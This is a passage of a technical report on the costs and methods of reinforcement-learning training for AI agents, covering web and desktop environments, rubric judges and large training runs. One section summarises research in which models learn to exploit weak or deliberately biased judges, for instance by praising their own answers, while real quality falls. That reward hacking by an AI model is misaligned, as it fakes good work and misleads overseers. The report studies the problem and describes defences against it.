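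A group training a very large model, though, has some reason to pay for careful work on each task, because the computing costs so much more. At Tinker's prices for the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the coding attempt priced earlier costs $1.87. Mechanize assumes 64 attempts in each of five runs, which brings the computing for one task to about $600.

A group that generates its own tasks avoids paying a supplier, but like a group that buys them, it has to find out which graders are broken.

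### Shared libraries

Some environments are free. Prime Intellect runs an Environments Hub, where users share packages that combine tasks, tools and a grader. The hub is part of the company's Lab platform, and MPost's *Prime Intellect Lab Goes Live As General Availability Platform* reports that users carried out more than 10,000 training runs during Lab's trial period. Prime Intellect has also paid bounties for new environments. Barber and Denain list versions of well-known benchmarks, textbook questions, AI research exercises and tool servers among the results, but little of this resembles a company's expense system or customer database.

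A task written for one training framework often won't run in another. OpenEnv, from Meta and Hugging Face, and NVIDIA's NeMo Gym address this by defining a common way for a framework to start an environment, send it actions and collect the reward. This saves programming time but doesn't make the graders more accurate. Likewise, the number of training runs on Lab is evidence of demand, not quality. A group that downloads an environment should still check its grader by hand before training.

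### Websites built by coding agents

A group can also have a coding agent build the websites. Chae and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology gave GPT-5.2 screenshots of real sites and had it write working imitations, each with its own database. The agent then tested each imitation in a browser and fixed the faults it found. It also wrote a programming interface that lets a grader read the database directly, while the model in training can only use the browser.

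The interface allows automatic checking of tasks. In one task on an imitation of an apartment-listing site, the model has to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and give the name and lowest rent of the first one. A short program makes the same request through the interface, which confirms that the task is possible and provides the answer that the grader expects.

Building a site, including about 50 tasks, took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, or about 7 cents per task. The method failed on 39 of 136 sites, most often because the agent left out a script to start the server or could not generate the tasks. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each working site cost about $5, or one four-thousandth of the commercial price.

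These sites are not equivalent to commercial ones. Four graduate students tested a small sample and found that 90% of the functions worked, though search worked only 81% of the time. 90% of the tasks were possible, but only 76% of the graders judged success correctly. Chae and colleagues trace most of the grading errors to database resets that filled the site with different random data, so the expected answer no longer matched. Running the checking program again exposes these errors, so they are fairly cheap to repair.

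*Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two other methods, developed at Apple. The first records real sites. While an agent carries out a task, a program stores every response from the site so that it can replay them later with the network switched off. Many requests contain a timestamp or session number that changes on each visit, so they match no stored response. The software compares these failed requests with recorded ones, identifies which parts vary, and creates a rule to ignore those parts. Kar's team kept 15,600 recordings in which an agent could still complete the task. A recording preserves the look of the real site, but it can't properly respond to a click that leads outside the recorded material.

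For the second method, the coding agent Claude Code wrote 2,810 invented sites. Each site combines a skill, such as choosing dates or filling in forms, with one of 1,160 subjects and one of 961 visual styles. Without the random subjects and styles, the sites were too similar. The sites have no server or database, so the browser stores data such as the contents of a shopping cart. At $3.60 per site, the collection would cost about $10,000, while the same number of commercial copies would cost $56 million.

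The method of copying real sites has also improved. By October 2026, *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) had reconstructed 244 sites from their addresses alone, with 12,984 tasks that its software had run and accepted. One part of the system explores a site and builds the copy, while an independent part tests the copy and directs repairs.

### Errors by a judging model

Kar's team couldn't write a program to grade every task, because many web tasks are open-ended. They had GPT-4o judge from the screenshots and actions of each attempt whether it met the task's criteria. If GPT-4o attributed a failure to the website, the software discarded the attempt. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with human verdicts 88% of the time.

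Whether 88% is good enough depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the judge is wrong about 12% of successes and 12% of failures. If the agent truly succeeds with probability p, the share of rewards that go to failed attempts is

0.12(1 − p) / [0.88p + 0.12(1 − p)]

When the agent succeeds half the time, 12% of the runs the judge marks as successful are actually failures. That share rises to 35% when the agent succeeds 20% of the time, and to 72% when it succeeds 5% of the time. A judge that works well enough on short web tasks could therefore mislead training on long ones, where successes are rare.

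*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) reduced false passes by making the judge stricter. A language model first breaks each task into separate facts. For instance, a request to list a museum's exhibitions with dates and descriptions becomes seven. GPT-4o then checks each fact against the screenshots, and the attempt earns a reward only if all of them hold. GPT-4o also checks that the agent's answer contains nothing the agent didn't see. Compared with human verdicts on 80 attempts, the stricter judge accepted fewer wrong attempts but rejected more correct ones, which is usually a good trade when successes are rare.

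### Two web agents and their cost

Kar's team trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model that can read images, to operate a browser from screenshots. They first fine-tuned it on 51,700 successful attempts by a larger Alibaba model, then used a variant of GRPO. One machine with eight B200 GPUs ran the training and also hosted the websites. Each update used four attempts at each of 256 tasks, with up to 25 actions per attempt, and took about 28 minutes:

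8 GPUs × 28 / 60 hours = 3.7 GPU-hours per update

3.7 GPU-hours × $7.99 = about $30

$30 / 1,024 attempts = about 3 cents per attempt

One pass through 10,000 tasks takes 39 updates, or about 146 GPU-hours and $1,200. Even ten passes would cost less than $12,000. Hosting the sites locally helped keep the cost low. It cut the time per action from about 1.5 seconds to 0.05–0.15 seconds, which made training as a whole 30 to 40% faster.

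The judge may cost more than the GPUs. If a screenshot takes 1,100 tokens and GPT-4o input costs $2.50 per million tokens, judging an attempt with 15 screenshots costs about 4 cents. A group could avoid that charge by running an open-weight judge on its own hardware, or by writing programs that read the site's final state, as Chae's team did.

The training raised the model's scores on three benchmarks that use live sites, from 28.6% to 39.2% on Online-Mind2Web, from 24.1% to 34.2% on DeepShop and from 21.8% to 33.5% on WebTailBench. These are averages over three runs, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The reinforcement learning used only invented sites. A version trained on the more realistic recordings instead scored lower on Online-Mind2Web, at 35.3%, but slightly higher on DeepShop.

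Kar's team chose the skills for the invented sites by watching a model attempt the Online-Mind2Web tasks. This could have tailored the training to that benchmark, but the equal gains on the other two suggest that it made little difference. MolmoWeb-8B, an agent of the same size, averaged 42.4% on the three benchmarks, higher than the 35.6% for Kar's agent. It learned by imitating more than 100,000 generated attempts and 30,000 human ones. The comparison favours MolmoWeb, which was allowed over three times as many steps and could retry some failed attempts.

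Bai's team, from Microsoft and two American universities, trained the same Alibaba model on live websites. They collected 292,092 tasks on 127,645 sites. Their example tasks mostly involve looking something up, such as the product code of a kitchen worktop, so an agent can practise without changing anything on the site. The software kept a list of sites that blocked the agent and stopped using those sites.

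In a speed test, 24 H100s and 128 processor cores produced 1,800 attempts in 30 minutes, with an average of 13 steps each. That is 12 GPU-hours, or $47, which is about 2.6 cents per attempt. The browsers used 64 core-hours, which would cost about $3 at E2B's processor price. Most of the speed came from letting each browser continue without waiting for the others. With 64 cores, the same work took 49 minutes this way and 264 minutes when the browsers waited for one another at each step.

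The training runs collected on the order of 40,000 attempts. Generating them at the measured speed would take about 270 GPU-hours and cost around $1,050, excluding weight updates and GPT-4o charges.

| Project | Training sites | Attempts | GPU time | Cost | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kar and colleagues | Invented | 40,000 in one pass | 146 B200-hours | $1,200 | 28.6% → 39.2% |
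| Bai and colleagues | Live | About 40,000 | 270 H100-hours, without updates | $1,050 | 26.2% → 42.9% |

The scores come from different benchmarks. Bai's test set has 1,167 tasks, all on sites the model never saw in training. GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a sample of 300 of these tasks, but it worked from screenshots with numbered labels because it couldn't give click positions accurately. The same judging system produced both the training rewards and the test scores, so the agent may have improved its score partly by learning what that system marks as correct.

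Much of the final score depended on choices by the training team that don't require more GPUs. The best score was 31.0% with half of the subject areas removed and 34.5% with all of them. Choosing tasks at random, without favouring hard ones, raised the best score to 38.2%, and stricter limits on the number of steps then added nearly five points. The team also had the model keep written notes, since it could otherwise forget the price of one product before looking up the next.

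The effect of removing subject areas suggests that a general web agent needs variety. Chae's team also found that scores tended to rise as they added sites. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate its own successful attempts, and its score on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, rose from 7.9% to 13.9%. A group with $20,000 would probably do better to buy thousands of rough sites than one polished copy.

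### Virtual desktops

Some business programs don't run in a browser, so an agent has to practise on a complete desktop in a virtual machine. In *OSGym* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each desktop needs a disk image of about 24 gigabytes, so a thousand separate copies would fill 24 terabytes. OSGym lets the desktops share one image and stores only what each desktop changes, which reduces disk use by 88%.

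The larger saving comes from putting many desktops on one server. Running 128 desktops costs about $300 a day with a server for each, but about $30 with 64 per server. The desktops rarely use the processor at once, so memory becomes the limit, and memory is much cheaper than processors. A desktop cost 23 cents a day on the cheapest machine Qin's team tested, and 78 cents on a machine with a newer processor and the same amount of memory.

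A thousand desktops would therefore cost between $230 and $780 a day, compared with $1,534 for a single machine with eight B200s at the median price. As with browsers, the GPUs account for most of the computing bill. Running the desktops takes some expertise, because default Linux settings are too low for 128 virtual machines on one server and cause failures without any error message. Qin's team also keeps a pool of desktops already running and moves a task to another desktop if its own fails.

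Qin and colleagues report that OSGym can collect about 1,420 attempts a minute. With around a thousand desktops, that rate allows only about 42 seconds per attempt. Real agents are much slower; in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), an agent that used GPT-5 averaged 891 seconds per task on OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 desktop tasks. At that speed, a thousand desktops would finish 67 attempts a minute, still enough for 40,000 in ten hours. The GPT-5 attempts cost 72 cents each, so 40,000 recordings for imitation would cost about $29,000, far more than Kar's or Bai's team spent to generate a similar number with an 8-billion-parameter model.

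A group may be able to do part of the training without desktops. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) reports that GRPO on generated websites raised a model's score from 24.5% to 31.4% on OSWorld and from 6.4% to 10.3% on MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The generated code records intermediate steps, so an attempt can earn partial credit, which made 4.4 times as many tasks useful for GRPO. Skills such as filling in forms probably carry over from web pages to desktop programs, but knowledge of a particular program's menus may not.

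### What the free sites lack

The strongest results with generated sites come from tasks such as shopping and looking up information, so they don't show that such sites would be enough for business software. In a program like Slack, many people change the same data at once, see different things depending on their permissions, and get notifications when something happens. Kar's invented sites have no server, so one user's changes never reach another. A developer that pays $300,000 for a faithful copy is presumably paying for such behaviour.

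The invented sites are also easier than real ones. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 56.9% of the test tasks on Kar's invented sites but averaged 24.8% on the three live benchmarks. After training, it solved 70.6% of the invented tasks in one attempt and 88.6% in at least one of eight attempts. A stronger starting model would learn little from many of these tasks. Harder generated tasks would help, but their graders would be more complicated to check.

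For some business work, a group can leave out the visual copy and concentrate on the data, the rules and the grader. Barber and Denain's interviewees describe environments in which the agent calls a program's functions directly instead of clicking. AppWorld, on which Pu's team trained its model, works this way. One founder said that agents still have to use the screen for programs that offer no such functions.

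A software company such as Salesforce or Slack could train an open-weight model on its own product without paying anyone for a copy. It already has the real program, knows its unusual cases, and can run a private version filled with invented customers. Barber and Denain describe partnerships between such companies and AI developers, including one between Benchling and Anthropic for work in biology. Other groups have to imitate the product, which Chae and colleagues warn may raise problems with intellectual property or terms of service. They recommend copying only sites whose owners have given permission.

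A company that only wants an agent for its own product may not need thousands of environments. Chae's team also made copies of individual WebArena sites and trained a separate agent on each copy. The agents kept improving over several rounds of training, with the largest gains on the shopping site and the content-management system, the site most like office software.

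## Ultramarine 1 Flash: professional work that no test can grade

A program can read a database to check whether an agent filed an expense report, but it can't determine whether a memo to a company's board gives sound advice. Much of the work in law, finance and consulting produces documents that only a specialist can judge, so an outside group that wants to train an agent for this work needs a reward that doesn't depend on tests.

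In October 2026, the company Paper Instruments reported in *Ultramarine 1 Flash* how it had applied reinforcement learning to GLM-5.3 Flash, using professional tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations. GLM-5.3 Flash is an open-weight model from Z.ai with 320 billion parameters, of which it uses 18 billion per token.

### The reported gains

The company reports the scores below on its product page, also titled *Ultramarine 1 Flash*. The average gain is 4.1 points.

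| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 Flash | Ultramarine 1 Flash | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI Knowledge Work | 52.0 | 59.3 | 7.3 |
| JobBench | 56.3 | 62.9 | 6.6 |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 4.2 |
| FrontierFinance | 50.7 | 53.3 | 2.6 |
| DiligenceBench | 48.2 | 50.6 | 2.4 |
| AutomationBench | 48.8 | 50.2 | 1.4 |

The largest gain is on PI Knowledge Work, the company's internal benchmark. The company also helped create DiligenceBench. The average gain on the other four benchmarks is 3.7 points. Some of the GLM-5.3 Flash scores are published results from other people's tests, so part of the difference could come from using a different test harness.

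The company reports that Ultramarine costs $0.13 per task to run on its internal benchmark, compared with $8.19 for Claude Fable 5, which scored slightly lower. Most of the saving comes from the starting model, which costs $0.10 per task. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored 58.3, a point below Ultramarine, at $0.11 per task. A group that only wants cheap office work of this quality may not need to train a model.

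### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for one task, each with a weight. A judging model reads the finished work and marks each criterion as met or unmet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the marks into a reward between 0 and 1:

R = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ|wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe things the work should contain, and the second covers criteria with negative weights, which describe faults.

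Suppose a memo on a possible acquisition earns 5 points for the right growth rate, 3 for noting that one customer supplies half the revenue, and 2 for flagging a lease that is about to expire. Inventing a figure has a weight of −4, and a memo that invents none earns 4 points. A memo that misses only the lease gets (5 + 3 + 4) / 14 = 0.86. If it also invents a figure, it gets 8 / 14 = 0.57.

Because the rewards are graded, eight attempts at a hard task are less likely to tie, and GRPO wastes fewer groups. But the judge's mistakes also have more effect. If eight memos are equally good and the judge wrongly credits one with an extra criterion, ordinary GRPO gives that memo an advantage of 2.65, as if it were the only success in the group, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. DeepSWE's version skips that division, so an error on the 2-point criterion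 would give the memo an advantage of only 0.14.

The wording of the criteria also matters. Paper Instruments gives an example in which an agent updates a board on version 7 of a forecast. The board can now approve the forecast and the general message for a roadshow (a series of presentations to investors), but lawyers still have to clear the exact wording and the projection tables. Of six sample answers, three make both points in different words. Of the other three, one covers only what the board can approve, one covers only the lawyers' clearance, and one gives only some valuation figures.

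| Criterion | Complete answers accepted | Incomplete answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow: uses the phrase "sole forecast basis" and puts the approval request before the legal caveat | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Too vague: "Provides a useful forecast update for the board" | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Fitting: separates the specific items the board can approve now from those the lawyers must still clear | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

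Training on the narrow criterion would teach the model to repeat a phrase. Under the vague one, a memo would get full credit even though it could lead the board to publish tables the lawyers hadn't cleared. To avoid both problems, the company writes each criterion as one claim that the judge can check against the document, and includes the facts and names the judge needs.

### Why the company generated its tasks

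Paper Instruments considered training on records of real users at work, but users often don't state their assumptions. Someone who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue. A rubric built from that conversation would penalize an equally valid answer that ranked them by market value. The company would also have had to reconstruct the user's files and software as they were at the time, so that several attempts could start from the same point.

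Experts can write tasks without such ambiguity, but the company judged that keeping them varied and well graded by hand would cost too much. *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark for research agents, reports over 2,800 hours of human work behind some 2,500 expert-written criteria, or more than an hour each. At $200,000 a year for full-time work, those hours would cost about $270,000. The company also thought that experts' rubrics still reject some defensible answers.

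It therefore generated all its tasks, with a separate procedure for each field. This let it choose the mix of subjects, discard tasks of the wrong difficulty, and make more tasks by spending more on computing.

### Sandboxes and the scale of training

Paper Instruments rents its sandboxes from E2B. According to E2B's promotional case study, *How Paper Instruments uses E2B to cut idle GPU time* (Mlejnsky, 2026), Paper Instruments runs thousands of attempts at once and keeps the grader isolated from the agent. It prepares the files and servers for a task, saves the sandbox's disk and memory, and starts every attempt from that copy. At E2B's price of 17 cents an hour each, a thousand small sandboxes cost as much per hour as 43 H100s, so starting them quickly and shutting them down promptly saves a significant amount of money.

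The case study doesn't report a GPU count or training cost. Updating all the weights of a model this large would take at least 64 H100s, at about $6,000 a day, and generating the attempts would take more GPUs. Training an adapter would take far fewer GPUs.

*RubricEM* (2026) reports that training a different agent with rubrics took 10,368 H100-hours over 20 days, which would cost about $40,600. At the upper end, Thomson Reuters used 368 B200s and at most three dozen engineers and scientists to develop Thomson, its own family of models. That cluster would cost $2.1 million a month, though the project covered more than agent training.

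### How often judges are right

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested several judges on medical and science answers. They compared each judge's verdicts with the majority vote of three frontier models. A false credit is a criterion that the judge marks as met but the majority rejects.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False credits, medicine | False credits, science |
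|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

Agreement with human experts is lower. The three frontier models scored 79.4 to 81.3 against the experts on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "unmet" verdicts and has a maximum of 100 for perfect agreement. Human graders agree with one another about as well, so a better judging model may not raise the score much. GPT-OSS-120B has open weights, so a group can run a judge close to GPT-5's level on its own GPUs.

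Researchers can check model-written rubrics on coding tasks, because tests show which repairs work. In *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explored a repository and wrote a rubric for each problem. When one repair passed the tests and another failed, the rubric scored the passing one higher 88.6% of the time. Results were significantly worse when the agent wrote the rubric without exploring the repository. A model that writes a rubric for a legal task probably also needs access to the case documents.

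### How models learn to please the judge

A judge's error rate before training can be misleading, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Mahmoud's team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 updates, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

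Between updates 200 and 450, the model lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A team that watched only the weak judge's reward would have missed this, because the reward kept rising almost to the end.

The most common error, a third of all false credits, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The fitting criterion in the board example covers both the board's approval and the lawyers' clearance. Paper Instruments allows such combinations when the parts belong together, but a careless judge could still credit the answer that covers only the board's approval.

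Even a strong judge can't make up for a poor rubric. After the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three frontier models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so the model learned to write longer answers with more false claims.

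Ultramarine shows no obvious sign of this, since it generates 6.5% fewer tokens than its starting model. But that count includes its reasoning, so the documents may have become longer. DiligenceBench also grades with rubrics, so a model that had learned to satisfy rubrics without writing better reports could still score higher.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge to measure how soon Qwen3-4B would exploit them during training. They added a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature, such as praising its own answer. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, after between 68 and 478 updates. It did so sooner if good answers already tended to have the feature. Ordinary training raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise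 lowered it to 36.1. A run of 50 updates might therefore show no problem even if a longer run with the same judge would fail.

Some defences are cheap. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random part of each rubric at every update, so the model can't rely on the same weak criteria each time. Dropping 30 to 50% worked best. Another option is to use several judges. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge, but giving more weight to confident judges and skipping attempts on which they disagreed did better than any single judge.

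Mahmoud's team also found a warning sign that needs no judge. They let the model see the rubric while it writes an answer, then compare how likely that answer was with the rubric and without it. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks while training is improving the answers. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 updates of when the frontier models rated the answers highest, so a team could use it to decide when to stop training.

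### What judging adds to each attempt

The judge can check all the criteria in one request or make a separate request for each. Suppose a document has 10,000 tokens, its rubric has 30 criteria of 60 tokens each, and the judge writes 100 tokens about each criterion. At Tinker's prices for Qwen3.8-27B, a single request costs 2.5 cents. Thirty requests cost 6.6 cents with the discount for repeated text and 23 cents without it. The 30-step coding attempt priced earlier cost 25 cents with the same model, so judging would add 10% to 90% to the cost of an attempt that size.

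Measured cost differences are often smaller. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judging each criterion in a separate request cost only 1.82 times as much as judging them all in one with the judge Luna, and 1.56 times as much with DeepSeek, because the judge writes about every criterion either way. RubricEM's agents produce long records, and scoring each one in a single request cut the estimated judging bill by 60 to 70%.

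Paying for more judging can improve the result. *MatrixReward* (2026) has the judge compare answers in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. The dollar figures below assume $2.50 per million tokens, the GPT-4o input price used earlier.

| Method | Requests per group of eight | Judge's tokens in the whole run | Cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark each answer alone | 8 | 0.07 billion | $175 | 56.1 |
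| Compare pairs on all criteria at once | 28 | 0.52 billion | $1,300 | 62.2 |
| Compare pairs on each criterion separately | 112 | 2.00 billion | $5,000 | 63.0 |

The first step up adds six points for about $1,100, while the second adds less than one point for $3,700. Long professional documents would cost more to compare, because the judge has to read two of them for each verdict.

Judging also takes time. *SeekJudge* (2026), a judge for agents that operate computers, added 18.3 seconds of overhead to each round of interaction, most of it spent waiting for verdicts. Running the judge while other attempts were still in progress cut the overhead to 7.9 seconds.

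### Domain knowledge and grading skill

A rubric writer has to know what a specialist would check. BigFinanceBench, which Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) built at OpenAI and the financial AI company Rogo, has 928 tasks written by experts. Its rubrics award points for choosing the right source, period and accounting definition as well as for the final figure. A group without such knowledge can't easily make up for it by reading the model's work, because non-specialists find errors hardest to spot in polished AI output, as Harvard D3 points out.

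Grading takes skills beyond subject expertise. An experienced lawyer may recognize a good memo and still write a criterion that rejects half the good ones. Somebody also has to compare the judge's grades with experts' grades, look for answers that score well but read badly, and add penalties for them. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and things to avoid, compared with 8.6% in the automatically generated rubrics that Mahmoud's team trained on.

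Synthetic tasks can reduce the need for domain knowledge when the task generator plants the answer. Harvey, a legal AI company, tests agents on invented collections of thousands of documents, with dozens of planted problems that a buyer's lawyers should find. Whoever plants an unfavourable clause knows the agent should report it, though a lawyer may still have to decide which problems would matter in a real deal. Generated rubrics are less reliable when nobody has planted an answer. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows that poor answers can earn full marks on rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question.

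Ultramarine's gains on the four outside benchmarks are the best evidence here that synthetic tasks can replace expert-written ones, but they are modest and no independent group has confirmed them. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports a larger gain from training on expert-written rubrics, but it isn't comparable with Ultramarine's because the model was tested in the same simulated business it was trained in. The data company Surge AI trained the older GLM 4.6 on a simulated customer-support business, and the model's pass rate on new tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8% after one pass through the training set.

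A fairer comparison would be to train two copies of one model with the same GPU budget, one on expert-written tasks and the other on synthetic tasks. Specialists would then see a document from each model and choose the better one without a rubric. At half an hour per pair, 500 comparisons would take 250 hours and cost about $24,000, less than RubricEM's GPU bill.

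## INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2: agent training on models above 100 billion parameters

Two other outside groups have described runs on very large models in more detail than Paper Instruments. Prime Intellect, a GPU rental and training company, released INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model, in November 2025. Cursor, which makes a code editor, released Composer 2 in March 2026, having trained it from a model with more than a trillion parameters. *INTELLECT-3* gives a GPU count and a duration. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains the methods in detail but gives no GPU count, so any cost figure for Composer 2 is an estimate.

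### Fitting the model into memory

Both are mixture-of-experts models. INTELLECT-3 uses only 12 billion of its parameters for each token, but the training engine has to store all 106 billion. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, it needs

106 billion × 16 bytes = 1,696 gigabytes

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so this would require thirteen of them. Prime Intellect used Muon, which calculates weight changes using one running average per parameter instead of two. That reduces the total to about 1,272 gigabytes, or about 40 on each of 32 GPUs.

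Each GPU also stores the output of every layer for the record it is processing, because training works backwards through the layers. The model has 46 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers per token at two bytes each. For a record of 48,000 tokens, this takes

46 × 48,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 18 gigabytes

Other temporary results also take up memory, and with the model spread over 32 GPUs, the team could fit at most 48,000 tokens. Some tasks needed at least 64,000. The team tried splitting each record between two GPUs, which allowed 256,000 tokens but halved the number of records in progress and made the results less accurate. It then moved the stored layer outputs to the machines' ordinary memory, which raised the limit from 48,000 to 72,000 tokens and reduced efficiency by only about 0.1%.

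By the same rule, Composer 2's starting model would need 16.6 terabytes, or the memory of 58 of the 288-gigabyte B300 GPUs that Cursor used. Cursor split each record across eight GPUs. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so later tokens take more work, and eight equal pieces would leave some GPUs waiting. So Cursor cut the record into 16 pieces and gave each GPU one from near the beginning and one from near the end.

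Hardware faults become routine with dozens of machines. The GPUs exchange results at every update, so one bad network part can slow them all. Prime Intellect tested the network before every run and used a program that traced slowdowns to the faulty machine. Cursor kept spare machines ready and saved finished attempts and the state of their sandboxes, so a crash would not erase hours of work.

### Different experts in the two engines

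A mixture-of-experts layer contains separate blocks of parameters called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Suppose the last place is between two experts with scores of 0.2501 and 0.2500. A rounding difference between the generation engine and the training engine can reverse their order. The two engines then send the token through different experts, and its probability may change much more than it would from rounding alone.

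Cursor dealt with this by replaying the routing. The generation engine records which experts it selected for each token in every layer, and the training engine uses the same ones. If a recorded expert's score in the training engine is implausibly low, Cursor uses that engine's own selection instead.

Prime Intellect dropped a token from the update if the engines disagreed too much on its probability, meaning that its training probability divided by its generation probability fell outside the range from 0.5 to 5. Piché's team had capped this ratio at 5 instead of dropping the token. For example, a token with a probability of 0.10 during generation and 0.04 during training has a ratio of 0.4, so Prime Intellect dropped it. If any token's ratio fell below 0.00001, the software discarded the whole attempt. Without such rules, a run could crash several days in. Prime Intellect used 480 H200s for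 reinforcement learning, which cost $53,000 a day at the median price, so a crash after three days wastes about $159,000.

Some of Cursor's problems were even harder to foresee. To speed up generation, it stored numbers in the expert layers in four bits, so the training engine had to round them the same way. When the conversion to four bits used a fast approximate division, training broke down after roughly a hundred updates. A group working from a description of the algorithm would have no reason to suspect the division, which did no harm in the eight-bit arithmetic used elsewhere.

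### Sending a trillion weights

At two bytes each, Composer 2's weights take up about 2.1 terabytes. Copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take 28 minutes, longer than a training update for INTELLECT-3. Cursor sent only the differences from the previous version. One update changes the weights so little that the compressed differences came to a few gigabytes. Five gigabytes would take four seconds to send over the same connection.

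Cursor uploaded these differences to ordinary cloud storage, and generation clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them from there, so the clusters needed no direct link to the training machines. With this setup, a group that can't rent several hundred GPUs in one place can rent the ones used for generation from several providers. The training engine still needs its own tightly connected cluster.

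### INTELLECT-3: imitation first

Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which Z.ai released alongside its fully trained version, GLM-4.5-Air. The run therefore shows what an outside group can do with a model before the developer's final training.

The team began with supervised fine-tuning on public datasets totaling about 217 billion tokens, more than 30 times the size of the CoderForge set. Most of the examples were solutions to mathematics, programming and science problems, with reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1 model. A shorter stage then added about 165,000 examples of tool use and software repair, and lengthened the records to 98,000 tokens.

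One pass through the 217 billion tokens takes about 10,900 GPU-hours, or $50,000, by the same approximation as for CoderForge. Long records and repeated calculations could triple both figures.

### INTELLECT-3: environments and sandboxes

For reinforcement learning, the team combined six kinds of environment, all available on Prime Intellect's public hub.

| Environment | Size | How the grader works |
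|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21,200 problems | A program compares answers, and a small judging model rechecks those marked wrong |
| Programming | 8,600 problems | Up to 15 tests per problem |
| Science | 29,300 problems | A program and a judging model |
| Logic | 11,600 problems of 29 types | A program for each type |
| Web research | 2,200 questions | Correct or incorrect final answer |
| Software repair | Over 20,000 repository images | The repository's tests |

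Only web research and software repair require long sequences of actions. The team first tested the web research environment on a 4-billion-parameter model. After imitating 884 examples, the model made about 62,000 attempts over 122 updates, and its reward rose. This let the team check inexpensively whether the environment worked before using it on hundreds of GPUs.

Each software repair attempt could take up to 200 turns, and the programming environment alone kept more than 4,000 sandboxes open. DeepSWE's team had solved its container problems by moving to Kubernetes, but Kubernetes became too slow at this scale. Each command went through a central server that recorded it in a database, and with thousands of sandboxes the delay reached 2.5 seconds per command. That adds more than eight minutes to an attempt with 200 commands.

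Prime Intellect built a separate service that sends commands straight to the sandboxes. Each sandbox signals when it is ready, so the software doesn't have to keep checking. A new sandbox starts in under ten seconds because it downloads only the files it needs first and fetches the rest in the background. The team ran up to 256 sandboxes on each machine. If a sandbox failed, the software excluded that attempt from training.

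### INTELLECT-3: GPU time and gains

Each update used 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks and took about 1,500 seconds. Of the 480 GPUs, 128 trained the model and 352 generated attempts.

480 GPUs × 1,500 / 3,600 hours = 200 GPU-hours per update

200 GPU-hours × $4.61 = $922 per update

$922 / 4,096 attempts = 23 cents per attempt

An attempt by INTELLECT-3 cost less than DeepSWE's 35 cents, although INTELLECT-3 has more than three times as many parameters. Many of its attempts were single answers, and a mixture-of-experts model does less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size. A large model therefore doesn't have to make each attempt expensive, but it does require a much larger cluster, which Prime Intellect filled with eight times as many attempts per update as DeepSWE used.

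Loading new weights in the middle of attempts saved over $900 per update, because each update took more than twice as long without it.

Prime Intellect does not give the number of updates, but it does give the size of the whole project. Both training stages and many experiments ran on 512 H200s over two months:

512 GPUs × 60 days × 24 hours = 737,000 GPU-hours

737,000 GPU-hours × $4.61 = $3.4 million

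This is an upper limit for the final model, and 80 times the GPU time of DeepSWE's run. If reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, it took about 800 updates and cost $744,000. The total is still less than $1 million with the estimate for fine-tuning included, so experiments and interruptions may have used most of the cluster's time. Prime Intellect probably paid less than these figures, since it trained in 2025 and rents out GPUs itself.

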